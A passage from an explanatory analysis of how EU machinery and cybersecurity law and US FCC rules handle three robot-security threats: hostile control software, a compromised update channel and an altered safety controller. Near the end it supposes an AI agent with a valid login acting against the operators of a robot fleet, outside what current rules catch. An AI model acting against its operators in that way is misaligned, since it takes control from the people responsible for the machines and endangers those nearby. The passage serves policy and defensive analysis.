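EU machinery law states its requirements broadly, and standards supply the detail. When the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show in another way that the robot meets those requirements.

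In September 2026, the Commission listed the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 under the old directive. Makers of robot arms can use the standard as evidence of compliance until the Regulation replaces the directive in January 2027. The listing doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Regulation, which has new requirements on corruption and malicious attempts. To create a presumption for those requirements, the Commission would have to list this standard or another one under the Regulation.

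A new listing might still leave gaps, because the presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. The cybersecurity clauses in ISO 10218 are very short, so a maker might need a second standard for security, or its own explanation of why its protection is adequate.

The standard's requirements for stops, speed limits and fences remain as useful after January as before, and a maker can still cite the arm's tests in the technical file. Without a new listing of the standard, however, the maker loses the legal advantage of authorities having to prove it wrong.

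### The Cyber Resilience Act

Regulation 2024/2847, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to most products that connect to a device or network, including robots, and to the maker's cloud services if the product needs them to work. A permission error like DJI's would therefore be a fault in the product as the law defines it. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers must report attacks from 11 September 2026 and meet most of the other requirements from 11 December 2027.

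Makers must fix security flaws without delay and normally provide the updates free of charge. They must do this for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and for longer if the product is expected to be used longer. A maker that sells the same robot in Europe and the United States in December 2027 might have to provide updates to European customers until at least December 2032, but its permission to send them to American customers is certain only until January 2029.

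Where technically feasible, makers must provide security updates separately from new features. Factories that put off updates because a new release might change how an arm moves could then install only the security fixes. A malicious release would also be a little easier to spot, since it is harder to hide other changes in a small update.

Where appropriate for the product, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out, and users must be able to postpone them. According to the law's introduction, automatic installation may not suit industrial settings, where an update could disrupt operations. In home robots, automatic installation fixes known flaws quickly, but it is also the fastest route for case 2.

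The Act requires makers to distribute updates securely and to protect programs, commands and settings against changes that the user has not authorised. The reference to the user could support an owner who objects to a change the maker wants, but it is weak protection against a hostile maker, because the maker also designs the screen where users approve changes.

If a maker learns that a malicious actor is exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Researchers who test robots in good faith, as Azdoufal and Laflamme did, don't trigger this duty.

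The first two deadlines are the same for serious break-ins at the manufacturer. The law gives the example of an attacker who puts malicious code into the channel through which a manufacturer releases security updates. This is similar to case 2, except that an intruder is responsible. A prompt warning could protect customers who haven't installed the release. It would come too late for a fleet that updates overnight, because the 24 hours start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack.

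Under the Act, a hostile maker would have to report itself, but authorities also have one way to act on suspicion. When they judge whether a product poses a significant risk, they must also consider non-technical factors, such as the findings of EU assessments of critical supply chains. This resembles the American approach, but authorities would apply it to particular products based on evidence about their suppliers, while the FCC excludes whole categories by place of production.

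### The laws in the three cases

| Rule | Case 1: hostile control software | Case 2: hostile update channel | Case 3: altered safety controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC listing | Requires no safeguard | Keeps out some new robots, according to where they are made | Requires no safeguard |
| FCC waiver | Lets makers repair approved models | Leaves the maker's channel open | Lets makers repair safety firmware |
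| Machinery Regulation | Control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks by outsiders | Covers an intruder in the channel, but not a hostile maker | Makers must protect safety software and record changes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers must control access and fix flaws | Makers must secure the channel and report break-ins | Makers must protect programs and settings |

An AI system that acts against its operators does not fit these categories well. An AI agent with a valid login to a fleet server has not broken in, and it is debatable whether a company's own software can be a "third party". The Machinery Regulation has a more suitable rule, which forbids control systems with self-evolving behaviour from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. This rule applies regardless of motive, but it may not cover a model that stops learning before the robot is sold.

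None of the four rules requires a safeguard that works without software. Lawmakers have a reason not to require one, because a relay that cuts the power suits a fenced arm but could make a humanoid fall on a child. They could instead require every maker to state publicly whether an ordinary update can change the safety controller. The published descriptions of Digit 5, for example, do not include this information. A maker could lie, but an independent laboratory could check the statement against the wiring and firmware of a robot bought in a shop, which is much easier than finding malicious code in every release.
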